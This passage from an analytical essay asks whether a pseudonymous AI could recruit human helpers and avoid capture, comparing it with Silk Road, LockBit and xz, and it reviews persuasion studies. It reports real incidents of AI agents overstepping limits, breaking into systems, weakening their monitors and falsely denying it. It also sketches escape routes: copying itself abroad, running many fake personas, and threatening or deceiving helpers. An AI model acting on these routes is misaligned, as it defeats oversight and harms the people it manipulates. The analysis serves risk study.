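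A human operator who steals the escrow or retires usually wants to spend the money safely. An AI has no retirement to pay for, so it might keep a market open long after a human would have quit. But its own operator could still take the money, and customers could not rule that out.

### Ross Ulbricht's arrest

Old forum posts led investigators to Ulbricht. In 2013 Gary Alford, a tax investigator, searched the web for the earliest mention of Silk Road and found a January 2011 forum post by someone called "altoid". Later in 2011, altoid had advertised for a programmer and told applicants to write to an email address containing Ulbricht's full name.

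On 1 October 2013 Ulbricht was working in a public library in San Francisco. A federal agent who had taken over a staff member's account messaged him to get him to log in as Dread Pirate Roberts. Two other agents then staged a quarrel behind him, and when he turned round, another took the laptop while it was open. It held a diary, accounts, years of chats and copies of identity documents. He had required these documents from his staff, which gave him leverage over them, and now the police had them. In December prosecutors announced charges against three of his staff, in the United States, Ireland and Australia. A judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

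Few people gave up on darknet markets after the arrest, even though they had just learned that the pseudonym they trusted belonged to a young man who had been careless with his email address and had kept their messages. Silk Road's sales had been about $300,000 a day. Soska and Christin believe that two competitors, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace, soon made up for the loss. Former staff and sellers opened Silk Road 2.0, which EMCDDA's *Darknet markets ecosystem* dates to 35 days after the original closed. By late January 2014, sales across all the markets were far above their level before the arrest, even though Sheep's operators had since robbed their customers.

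Buyers and sellers became more careful for a while. Cannabis, which carries lighter penalties than most other drugs, rose to as much as half of all sales after the arrest and again after later shocks, and the mix of drugs sold took two or three months to return to normal. Soska and Christin suggest that people were avoiding the more heavily punished drugs. The evidence is weaker for the October 2013 arrest than for the later shocks, because their data have a gap around the closure and come from different markets before and after it.

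Silk Road 2.0's staff included an undercover agent. In November 2014 police closed the site along with several smaller markets and arrested its administrator, Blake Benthall. Within weeks, total sales across these kinds of markets had recovered to more than half their previous level.

Later closures had similarly modest effects. After police shut two of the largest markets in 2017, 15 percent of buyers in an online survey said they used such sites less and 9 percent said they had stopped, while more than half felt unaffected, according to UN figures quoted by Drug Policy Facts. Morgenthaler and Childs, who study these communities at Griffith University, write that some markets welcome established sellers from closed sites as "refugees" and waive their joining fees. But closures may also do more lasting damage. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which followed 12 markets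 through 2019, found evidence that closures deterred some people and that others moved elsewhere. TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* suggests that operators have become less likely to rebuild a whole market after a police raid.

Buyers and sellers kept cooperating because they wanted to trade with one another and could do so on any site with ratings and escrow. Ulbricht's own influence ended with his arrest in the library. An AI might manage succession better, since a copy with the same memory and passwords could take over within minutes, whereas Ulbricht's former staff had to build a new site and persuade everyone to come back. But the police would also be looking for copies, and after Silk Road 2.0 a careful seller would wonder whether a familiar operator was really an undercover agent.

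### The takeover of LockBit

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and police forces from several other countries took control of LockBit's servers. They rewrote the website on which LockBit threatened its victims, using its countdown clocks to announce revelations about the group. Affiliates who logged in to their control panel found messages addressed to them by username. In these, the police said they had the affiliates' chats and the details of their attacks, and blamed the poor security of the group's leader, who called himself LockBitSupp.

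The agency also announced that it had found data stolen from companies that had paid LockBit to delete it. Victims pay a ransom only if they have some confidence that the criminals will keep their word, so the announcement damaged LockBit's business with victims as well as with affiliates.

LockBitSupp was still free and had a new website running within a week. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity. In May the British, American and Australian governments named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and placed him under sanctions, which made it legally risky for many victims to pay. The person using the LockBitSupp account denied being Khoroshev, who remains in Russia, where those governments can't arrest him. According to the American indictment, Khoroshev had contacted the authorities after the takeover and offered his services in exchange for the identities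 of his competitors. Affiliates who read that would have had good reason to wonder whether he might trade information about them too.

The agency had identified 194 affiliates as of February, and by May it put the number still active at 69. Its figures also undermined LockBit's reputation for making people rich, since 39 of the 119 affiliates who had begun negotiating with victims seemed never to have received a payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's income fell by about 79 percent in the second half of 2024.

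The police deserve only part of the credit. In March 2024 the leaders of ALPHV, another large ransomware group, disappeared with a $22 million ransom without paying the affiliate who had carried out the attack. Affiliates of other groups now had reason to distrust their own leaders. Many moved to a new group called RansomHub, which let them collect the ransom themselves and pass on a 10 percent fee, so the leaders never held the affiliates' money.

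LockBit survived even after somebody broke into its control panel in May 2025 and published thousands of its negotiation messages. That September the group released a new version of its software, and it was soon attacking companies again. So the damage to its name was severe but not permanent, and criminals who saw a chance of profit were willing to work with it again.

After Ulbricht's arrest, most of his customers were willing to carry on with someone else. The LockBit operation drove away well over half of the leader's helpers, though he remained free to keep working. Jia Tan's career also ended without an arrest, because the account became useless once Andres Freund published what he had found. An AI that no one could imprison would be just as exposed to such losses. Its helpers would leave for the same reasons if the police published its messages or showed that it had kept records on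 them.

### How an AI can be stopped

Prison is only one way to stop somebody, and the other ways work at least as well on an AI. The company that runs an agent can turn it off or retrain it. Banks and websites can close its accounts, and people it has harmed can sue its operator. Retraining may be more thorough than prison, because it may change what the model tries to do, while a prisoner can come out with the same plans.

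Misconduct by AI agents in 2026 gave the first real evidence of how quickly companies find out what their agents have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. In July one of them submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police learned the tip's source about two months after it was sent and called the delay "unacceptable".

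OpenAI had a more serious case in June, when one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June.

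Two or three months is fast compared with the human cases. Silk Road had been open for more than two and a half years when the FBI arrested Ulbricht, LockBit had operated for over four years when governments named its leader, and nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The companies had a great advantage because they ran the agents themselves. Alford had to start with a search engine, but an investigator who wants to know what an agent did can start with its developer's records.

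The agents also made little effort to hide. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. An agent that meant to deceive its developer would presumably be harder to trace, and the published cases include only those that somebody noticed. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might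 be harmless overeagerness but had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents are poor evidence that immunity from arrest makes an agent a better criminal. Fear of prison gives a human a strong reason to be careful, and the sellers who lasted for years on the drug markets were presumably careful. The agents in Anthropic's tests were bold and left a trail. Such boldness might let an AI attempt more than a human would dare, but it would also shorten most of its pseudonymous careers.

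A delay of two months may also matter more when the suspect is an AI. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei predicts, an AI could do between 20 months and nearly 17 years of one person's work in two unnoticed months. That is plenty of time to write software or search for victims. Speed is much less useful for winning people's help, because people still answer at their own pace. An AI following Jia Tan's plan would therefore have to remain unnoticed for many months.

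One copy of a model can also face restrictions because of what another copy did, whereas Ulbricht's competitors gained customers when the FBI arrested him. A developer that discovers a dangerous habit in one agent has reason to restrict or retrain every agent built on the same model, which could end the careers of a thousand copies on the same day. After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

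All of this depends on someone being able to act. MJ Rathbun, which switched between several companies' models, stopped only when its operator chose to stop it. An agent running on a downloaded model would not need those companies. Police could still arrest its operator, and a hosting company could still disconnect a rented server, but someone would first have to find them. An AI that had copied itself to machines in several countries without its operator's knowledge would come closest to being immune from capture. No human actor has had that protection, and none of the disclosed incidents went nearly that far.

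An AI's helpers would be as easy to arrest as a human client's helpers. American courts have imprisoned people who hosted laptops for North Koreans, and European police have arrested many of Russia's hired saboteurs, while the clients stayed abroad. A helper working for an AI also could not bargain for a shorter sentence by testifying against his client, unless prosecutors wanted the AI's passwords or location.

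Fear of capture may have ended some pseudonymous careers that the police were not close to ending. In April 2011 Gavin Andresen, who had taken over much of the work on Bitcoin, wrote to Satoshi that he had agreed to give a talk at the CIA. Satoshi never replied to him again. Nobody knows whether the talk was the reason, and Satoshi had already been withdrawing for months. If it was, Satoshi left because of a fear that an AI might never have had.

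### Unmasking pseudonyms with AI

A pseudonym has usually been safe because finding the person behind it took more work than anyone wanted to do. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that language models can now do much of that work. Their system reads everything an account has posted and notes clues such as the writer's job, city and interests. It searches for people who fit, then compares the best candidates in detail and decides whether any of them is the writer.

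The researchers tested the system on accounts whose owners they already knew, so that they could check its answers. In one test they used members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, and removed the details that directly identified them. In another they split Reddit users' histories in two and had the system match the halves. At a setting where 90 percent of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68 percent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. With access to the web, an AI agent could do in minutes what might take a human investigator hours.

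People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to hide, so the method would probably do worse against someone like Satoshi, who revealed almost nothing personal in hundreds of messages. But a single lapse can expose even a careful person. Altoid's post with the email address was one such lapse, made in Silk Road's first year, and it took a patient investigator to find it. A system that can read every old post on a forum for a few dollars would make such lapses much more dangerous.

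An AI agent is less exposed to this kind of search because it has no school friends, former employers or old hobby accounts. A search might still lead to its operator if the operator has discussed the project elsewhere or written the agent's instructions in a recognisable style. As unmasking gets easier, human actors will lose more of the protection that made their careers possible than an AI will.

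The AI's helpers are in the same position as other humans. Someone who sells his services under a false name on a criminal forum has left years of posts that the police can search with the same tools. The AI that hires him can search them too, and could use what it finds to choose reliable people or to threaten them. Anyone who understood this would want much more money to work for a stranger, and some people would stop altogether.

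## Persuasion, and whether persuaded people act

People who fear being caught want more in return for their help, but some people will help a stranger for nothing because they already want what the stranger wants. If pseudonymous actors won help mainly by writing well, a model that writes better than they did should win more. If they won it mainly because people already believed in their cause, better writing would add less, and an AI would first have to find a cause that suited its plans.

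### Followers who were already there

Q's followers had heard much of the story before. A rumour spread in 2016 that leading Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizza restaurant. A man who believed it fired a rifle inside the restaurant that December, almost a year before Q's first post. Other anonymous posters had also claimed to be government insiders with secrets about Hillary Clinton, but none of them built a comparable following. Q's audience kept growing even after early posts wrongly predicted her arrest within days. Q must have had some skill or luck that the others lacked. The posts were full of riddles for readers to work out together, and a few enthusiasts shared them on YouTube and Reddit. But most of those readers already supported Donald Trump and distrusted his opponents, so Q didn't have to change their minds about much.

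Satoshi Nakamoto's first supporters had wanted digital cash for years. A programmer who wanted money outside government control needed little persuading to try a working version. Cryptographers on the mailing list and its forerunners had discussed digital cash since the 1990s, and Hal Finney had built his own system in 2004. Martti Malmi, a Finnish student and early volunteer, introduced himself to Satoshi as a member of an anti-state web forum. In November 2008 Satoshi wrote to the list that Bitcoin would attract libertarians if someone could explain it properly, and added, "I'm better with code than with words though." Early users could also create coins on an ordinary computer, and the coins might one day be worth something.

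Q and Satoshi both had rivals who offered similar things to the same people and failed, so having a cause was not enough to win followers. But their followers sought them out, so neither had to persuade indifferent strangers to listen. Most experiments on AI persuasion also leave out this step, because the researchers pay people to listen.

### Changing what people think

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points in a conversation of about nine minutes.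 The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, worked best. Models told to supply information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than that plain instruction. Giving the model personal details about its partner never added more than one point, so an AI recruiter might not gain much from studying each target. Telling GPT-4o to supply information also lowered the share of its claims that were accurate, from 78 percent to 62 percent. Extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024, so an agent would not need a leading company's model to be this persuasive.

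Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders had mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a tougher comparison. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them, they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

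The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a human volunteer would have to accept similar limits, or people would wonder how it typed so fast. It would then be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and still far more persuasive than most people who write to a tired software maintainer.

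All these participants had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find chances to argue during ordinary use. Its 3,160 participants, all American voters, first spent four weeks using an assistant built to resemble ChatGPT. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

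Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hints would have changed the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Four in ten users in the hints group never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. That explains only part of the weak effect, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people the assistant did reach, and users who gave it more openings were no more persuaded. The hints group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

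The researchers had told the assistant to be discreet, and its remarks on the subject were about a quarter as long as those in the open conversation. Q and Satoshi did not need to be discreet, because their readers had come for the subject. The experiment is therefore most informative about an AI that tries to win over its ordinary users without their noticing, and the result is discouraging for that plan.

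### The Zurich test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that AI had written them. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

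*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that the forum's moderators later released. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked the best. In one version of the test, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. About 43 percent of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the invented characters included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

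According to iAfrica, the researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often posters said their view had changed. The draft also reported that no user had said they suspected an AI wrote the comments.

The moderators learned of the test only after it had ended. They objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers had falsely told the models in their instructions that users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the test "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (The Week, *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*). The university issued a warning to the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit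 draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

The result is also weaker than it sounds. Each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 versions, so the AI was competing mostly with people who made much less effort. Forum members pointed out that the researchers could not be sure that everyone the AI accounts interacted with was human. Awarding a delta requires no sacrifice, and people on this forum have invited others to change their minds. The test is good evidence that AI accounts with invented lives could take part in a busy community for four months, but it leaves open whether anyone they persuaded would have done them a favour.

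### Signatures and small donations

People can change their minds without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signers gave the campaign group their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

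The gains seemed less impressive when the act took money or effort. Participants in the first experiment gave the campaign group an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also earn money for the group by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the conversation produced only 2.3 extra clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, about child poverty.

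The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. Information about the issue was very effective at changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

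The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. This finding is exploratory and needs repeating, and signing a petition one already supports requires little sacrifice. Still, it fits what happened with Q and Bitcoin. An AI looking for helpers would probably do better to find people who already agree with it and ask them to act than to try to convert sceptics.

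Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. In text chats, the canvassers and the AI asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The canvassers may have done better in person. Even so, the result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI would outdo trained humans when a request requires a sacrifice, but only slightly, because 21 pence out of an unexpected £1 is a very small sacrifice.

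### Bad advice and broken rules

Another experiment gave people a financial reason to resist persuasion. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a chat partner pushed them towards one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, and was assigned to promote the wrong answer about half the time. In the main experiment, which had 1,242 participants, quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a person.

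When the promoted answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Many quiz takers would have made those mistakes anyway, so their accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People working alone got 70.2 percent of answers right, compared with 62.4 percent when a human tried to mislead them and 55.1 percent when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by nearly twice as much. However, a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant overall difference from the human persuaders, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people.

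Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with each question, while the humans held steady. When a quiz taker remained confident of the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one, that person's later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Quiz takers seem to have learned to discount Claude's advice once they had caught it misleading them. Jia Tan avoided this problem by sending good patches until the backdoor was ready, and an AI could do the same.

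Advice can also persuade people to break a rule for their own benefit. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), 1,572 participants reported the result of a die roll and could lie for money. Some had first read advice written by people or by GPT-2, an early language model. Honest reports would average 3.5. In a later version of the paper, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants who had no advice already exaggerated, reporting an average of 3.98. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59, while AI advice to be honest had no effect (4.00).

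GPT-2 wrote clumsily by today's standards, yet its advice corrupted people as much as human advice did, even when they knew its source, so eloquence can hardly explain the effect. The advice to lie gave people an excuse to make more money, while following the advice to be honest meant giving money up. Hosting laptops for a stranger offers a similar temptation, but it carries a real chance of prison, which people in the die-rolling experiment did not face.

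In later research, the roles were reversed and people gave instructions to machines. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to spell out each action. The machines also carried out completely dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. An AI might therefore find accomplices more easily if it did the lying itself and gave them a part that looked innocent, though nobody in these experiments took orders from an AI.

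### A week of conversation with a stranger

Romance-baiting fraud is clear evidence that people will make large sacrifices for someone they know mainly through text messages. The fraudsters befriend or court a victim for weeks or months and then recommend a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined how well an AI could do the befriending.

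Researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would be chatting with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One was actually an AI. For seven days the volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each partner, keeping the conversation platonic, and then rated how much they trusted each one. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished.

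The volunteers trusted the AI more overall than the human partner, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The gap was clearest in emotional trust. They also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of all their messages, and one found its company "almost addictive". The AI persuaded 46 percent of them to install its app, compared with 18 percent for the human partner.

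Those percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time if all four also installed the AI's app, and about 18 percent of the time if nobody installed both. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some people may simply have preferred the tool.

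The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues accept that real fraudsters, with months of practice and often under threat of violence, would probably do better. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a fraudster's targets can stop replying at any time. The study is therefore better evidence that an AI can keep a willing person's affection for a week than that it can win a stranger's attention.

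Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside the fraud compounds of South-East Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff did the early messaging. All 34 insiders who discussed AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the gangs still handed each victim to senior human staff when it was time to ask for money. The gangs had a strong interest in using whatever worked best, and they did not trust software to make that request. Their judgement was based on the models of 2024 and 2025, and today's models are much more capable.

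### What remains after weeks or months

| Experiment | Effect measured | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinion after talking with GPT-4o | full effect | 36 to 42% of it after one month |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinion after talking with an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
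| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence | no detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude's lead over human persuaders | 13 points on the first question | about 4 points on the tenth |

The social media figures come from a side test in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss the subject with a chatbot that favoured it. Human persuasion faded at least as fast. The human persuaders in the 2026 study moved opinions by 7.3 points at first, but the researchers could detect no effect five to ten months later.

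A conversation whose effect fades within months could still get someone to run a single errand. But an actor who wants lasting help will keep talking to people, so it matters more whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The evidence is thin and mixed. Eight weeks of hints produced no sign of a growing effect, and Claude's influence shrank over ten questions, but Gressel's volunteers were still eager to talk to the AI after a week. None of these experiments gave people the things that kept the human actors' helpers involved, such as wages, friends in the same movement or a project they were proud of.

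No experiment here measured help that carried a serious risk, and no ethics board would allow one that asked people to commit a real crime. The most anyone gave up was a little money, an email address or a few minutes with an app. These results make it likely that an AI can get a first small favour at least as easily as a skilled human can. To judge whether it could get someone to risk prison, we have to look at cases where humans have done so, in which money, deception and shared beliefs have each been enough to persuade some people.

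Shared beliefs may be the most useful of these to an AI that wants help for months, because believers can keep helping when the persuader is silent. Bitcoin's volunteers carried on without Satoshi, and many of Q's followers kept believing after the posts stopped in December 2020. An AI could join almost any existing movement and offer it tireless, competent work. But volunteers expect their work to serve the cause, which would limit what the AI could ask of them. Russia's handlers got around this by lying about who lived in the house they wanted burned, but a volunteer who stays for two years has plenty of time to notice the work's real purpose.

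## One actor behind many personas

Jia Tan spent more than two years winning over one maintainer, and a person who writes his own messages can't keep up many relationships like that. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, each under a different persona with its own name, account and history. So even if an AI were much worse than a human at winning any one person's help, it could still end up with more helpers.

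### Many small chances

The number of people who help is

people contacted × share who agree × share who deliver.

Suppose a human recruiter writes to 200 people, 10 percent of them agree, and half of those do what they promised. An AI that people find less convincing gets only 1 percent to agree, but it writes to 200,000:

200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 helpers for the human

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,000 helpers for the AI

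If the AI contacts a thousand times as many people as the human and persuades a tenth as large a share of them, it still gets a hundred times as much help. It would stay ahead until its success rate fell to a thousandth of the human's. The persuasion experiments give little reason to expect its rate to be even ten times lower, although the participants had agreed to listen.

Large numbers of helpers are useful for work that almost anyone can do, such as signing a petition, running an errand or keeping a laptop in a spare room. The AI may run out of money before it runs out of willing people. At $25 each, the median pay on RentAHuman, its 1,000 helpers would cost $25,000.

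Being able to approach many people doesn't help an AI that needs one particular person. Only Lasse Collin, for example, could make Jia Tan a maintainer of XZ Utils. At the rates above, the human would have a 5 percent chance of getting Collin's help and the AI 0.5 percent. But an attacker often doesn't care which program he gets into. If 300 small projects would serve equally well, an AI could court all their maintainers at once and expect to win over one or two (300 × 0.005 = 1.5), while a human courting a single maintainer would have a 5 percent chance.

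One actor can also use several personas to pressure the same person, as probably happened with the accounts that complained to Collin. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry about this on a much larger scale. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so many apparently independent accounts can make a fringe view look like common sense.

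Contacting more people also makes it more likely that someone will report the approach. Suppose one person in a thousand does. The human who contacts 200 people has an 82 percent chance of not being reported (0.999^200), while the AI that contacts 200,000 should expect about 200 reports. Reports hardly matter to someone offering €9 for a walk in circles, but a single report to the police could ruin an attempt to recruit arsonists. An AI that recruits in bulk would therefore do best with jobs that look innocent.

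### What a new name costs

Anyone who can take a new name for free can cheat, drop the old name and come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled how this affects a community of strangers. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can look up a name's past behaviour, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

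With permanent names, members can punish whoever cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so nobody gains by cheating. This stops working when members can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them. The community can protect itself by having established members take advantage of newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with this until they have a history worth keeping.

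Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. The loss to the community is modest, with the average score falling by about 5 percent if a tenth of the members leave each round. But the loss comes from mistreating newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The drug sellers who lost their ratings when Evolution closed paid such dues when they had to accept lower prices for about three months.

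A simplified calculation, which is not Friedman and Resnick's own model, gives an idea of how large the dues must be. Suppose cooperation is worth *c* to an actor each round, cheating brings an extra *g* once, and a gain in the next round is worth *d* times as much as the same gain now. An actor with a permanent name who cheats loses all future cooperation, so he stays honest if

g ≤ dc / (1 − d).

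With c = 10, g = 40 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 90, and cheating doesn't pay. If he can return in the next round under a new name, he loses nothing unless the new name has an entry cost, *F*. He then stays honest only if

dF ≥ g,

which means that F must be at least 40 / 0.9, or about 44.

An honest newcomer who planned to stay would still accept this, because a long run of cooperation is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to him. But one who expected to stay only five rounds would not, because those rounds are worth about 41.

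F applies to every persona, so an actor with 1,000 of them faces a total of about 44,000. That would be a strong deterrent if F were the same for everyone. Online, though, newcomers mostly have to put in time and work, such as months of good patches, which is much less of a burden for an AI than for a person. Suppose the burden is a hundredth as large. F is then about 0.44 for each of the AI's personas, and each could gain 40 by cheating. Maintainers could demand a hundred times as much work, but F would then be about 4,400 for a human. Membership is worth only 100, so no honest human would join. Friedman and Resnick described the same problem with entry fees, which keep poor people out if they are high enough to deter rich cheats.

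The AI still has to wait for people to answer. It risks discovery while it waits, and its developer might replace the model before the effort succeeds.

Setting up many personas costs very little money. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what underground sellers charge to get a fake account past platforms' text-message checks. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. A thousand American personas would cost about $260 if every verification worked. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent.

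One country's strict rules do little to protect other countries, because most Facebook users would never notice that an account commenting on American politics came from a country where fake accounts cost less. WhatsApp and Telegram show phone numbers, so a persona on either service needs a local number. In the month before national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, probably because propagandists were buying them.

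A bare account has a phone number but no history, so some operators have also automated the work of building one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that ran more than 1,000 fake accounts on X to influence Malaysian politics. Anthropic linked the platform to an Istanbul technology company. The software made each account behave like a real person's for a while before using it for political influence.

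### AI personas on social media

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a "swarm" as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses and need little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of AI influence campaigns. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people closely direct sets of AI personas. At the third, agents change their own messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest, swarms also revise their intermediate goals.

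In October 2026 they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running campaigns at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with the AI supplying volume and translation, and people supplying local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust.

Some campaigns seem to have reached the third rung. Citing security researchers and anonymous American officials, *The New York Times* reported in September that Iran, China and groups in Israel had each used agents built on freely available Chinese models. According to the reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages with very little human involvement. The campaigns were crude, but no AI company could shut the agents down, because the operators could run the models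 on their own hardware.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in American cities. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes what looks like the same operation, with the same kind of personas, political memes and attacks on Republicans. By Meta's count, just 31 Instagram accounts attracted about 79,400 followers. Meta mentions AI only as the source of some of the network's content, so it's unclear how much of the audience the AI agents won by themselves.

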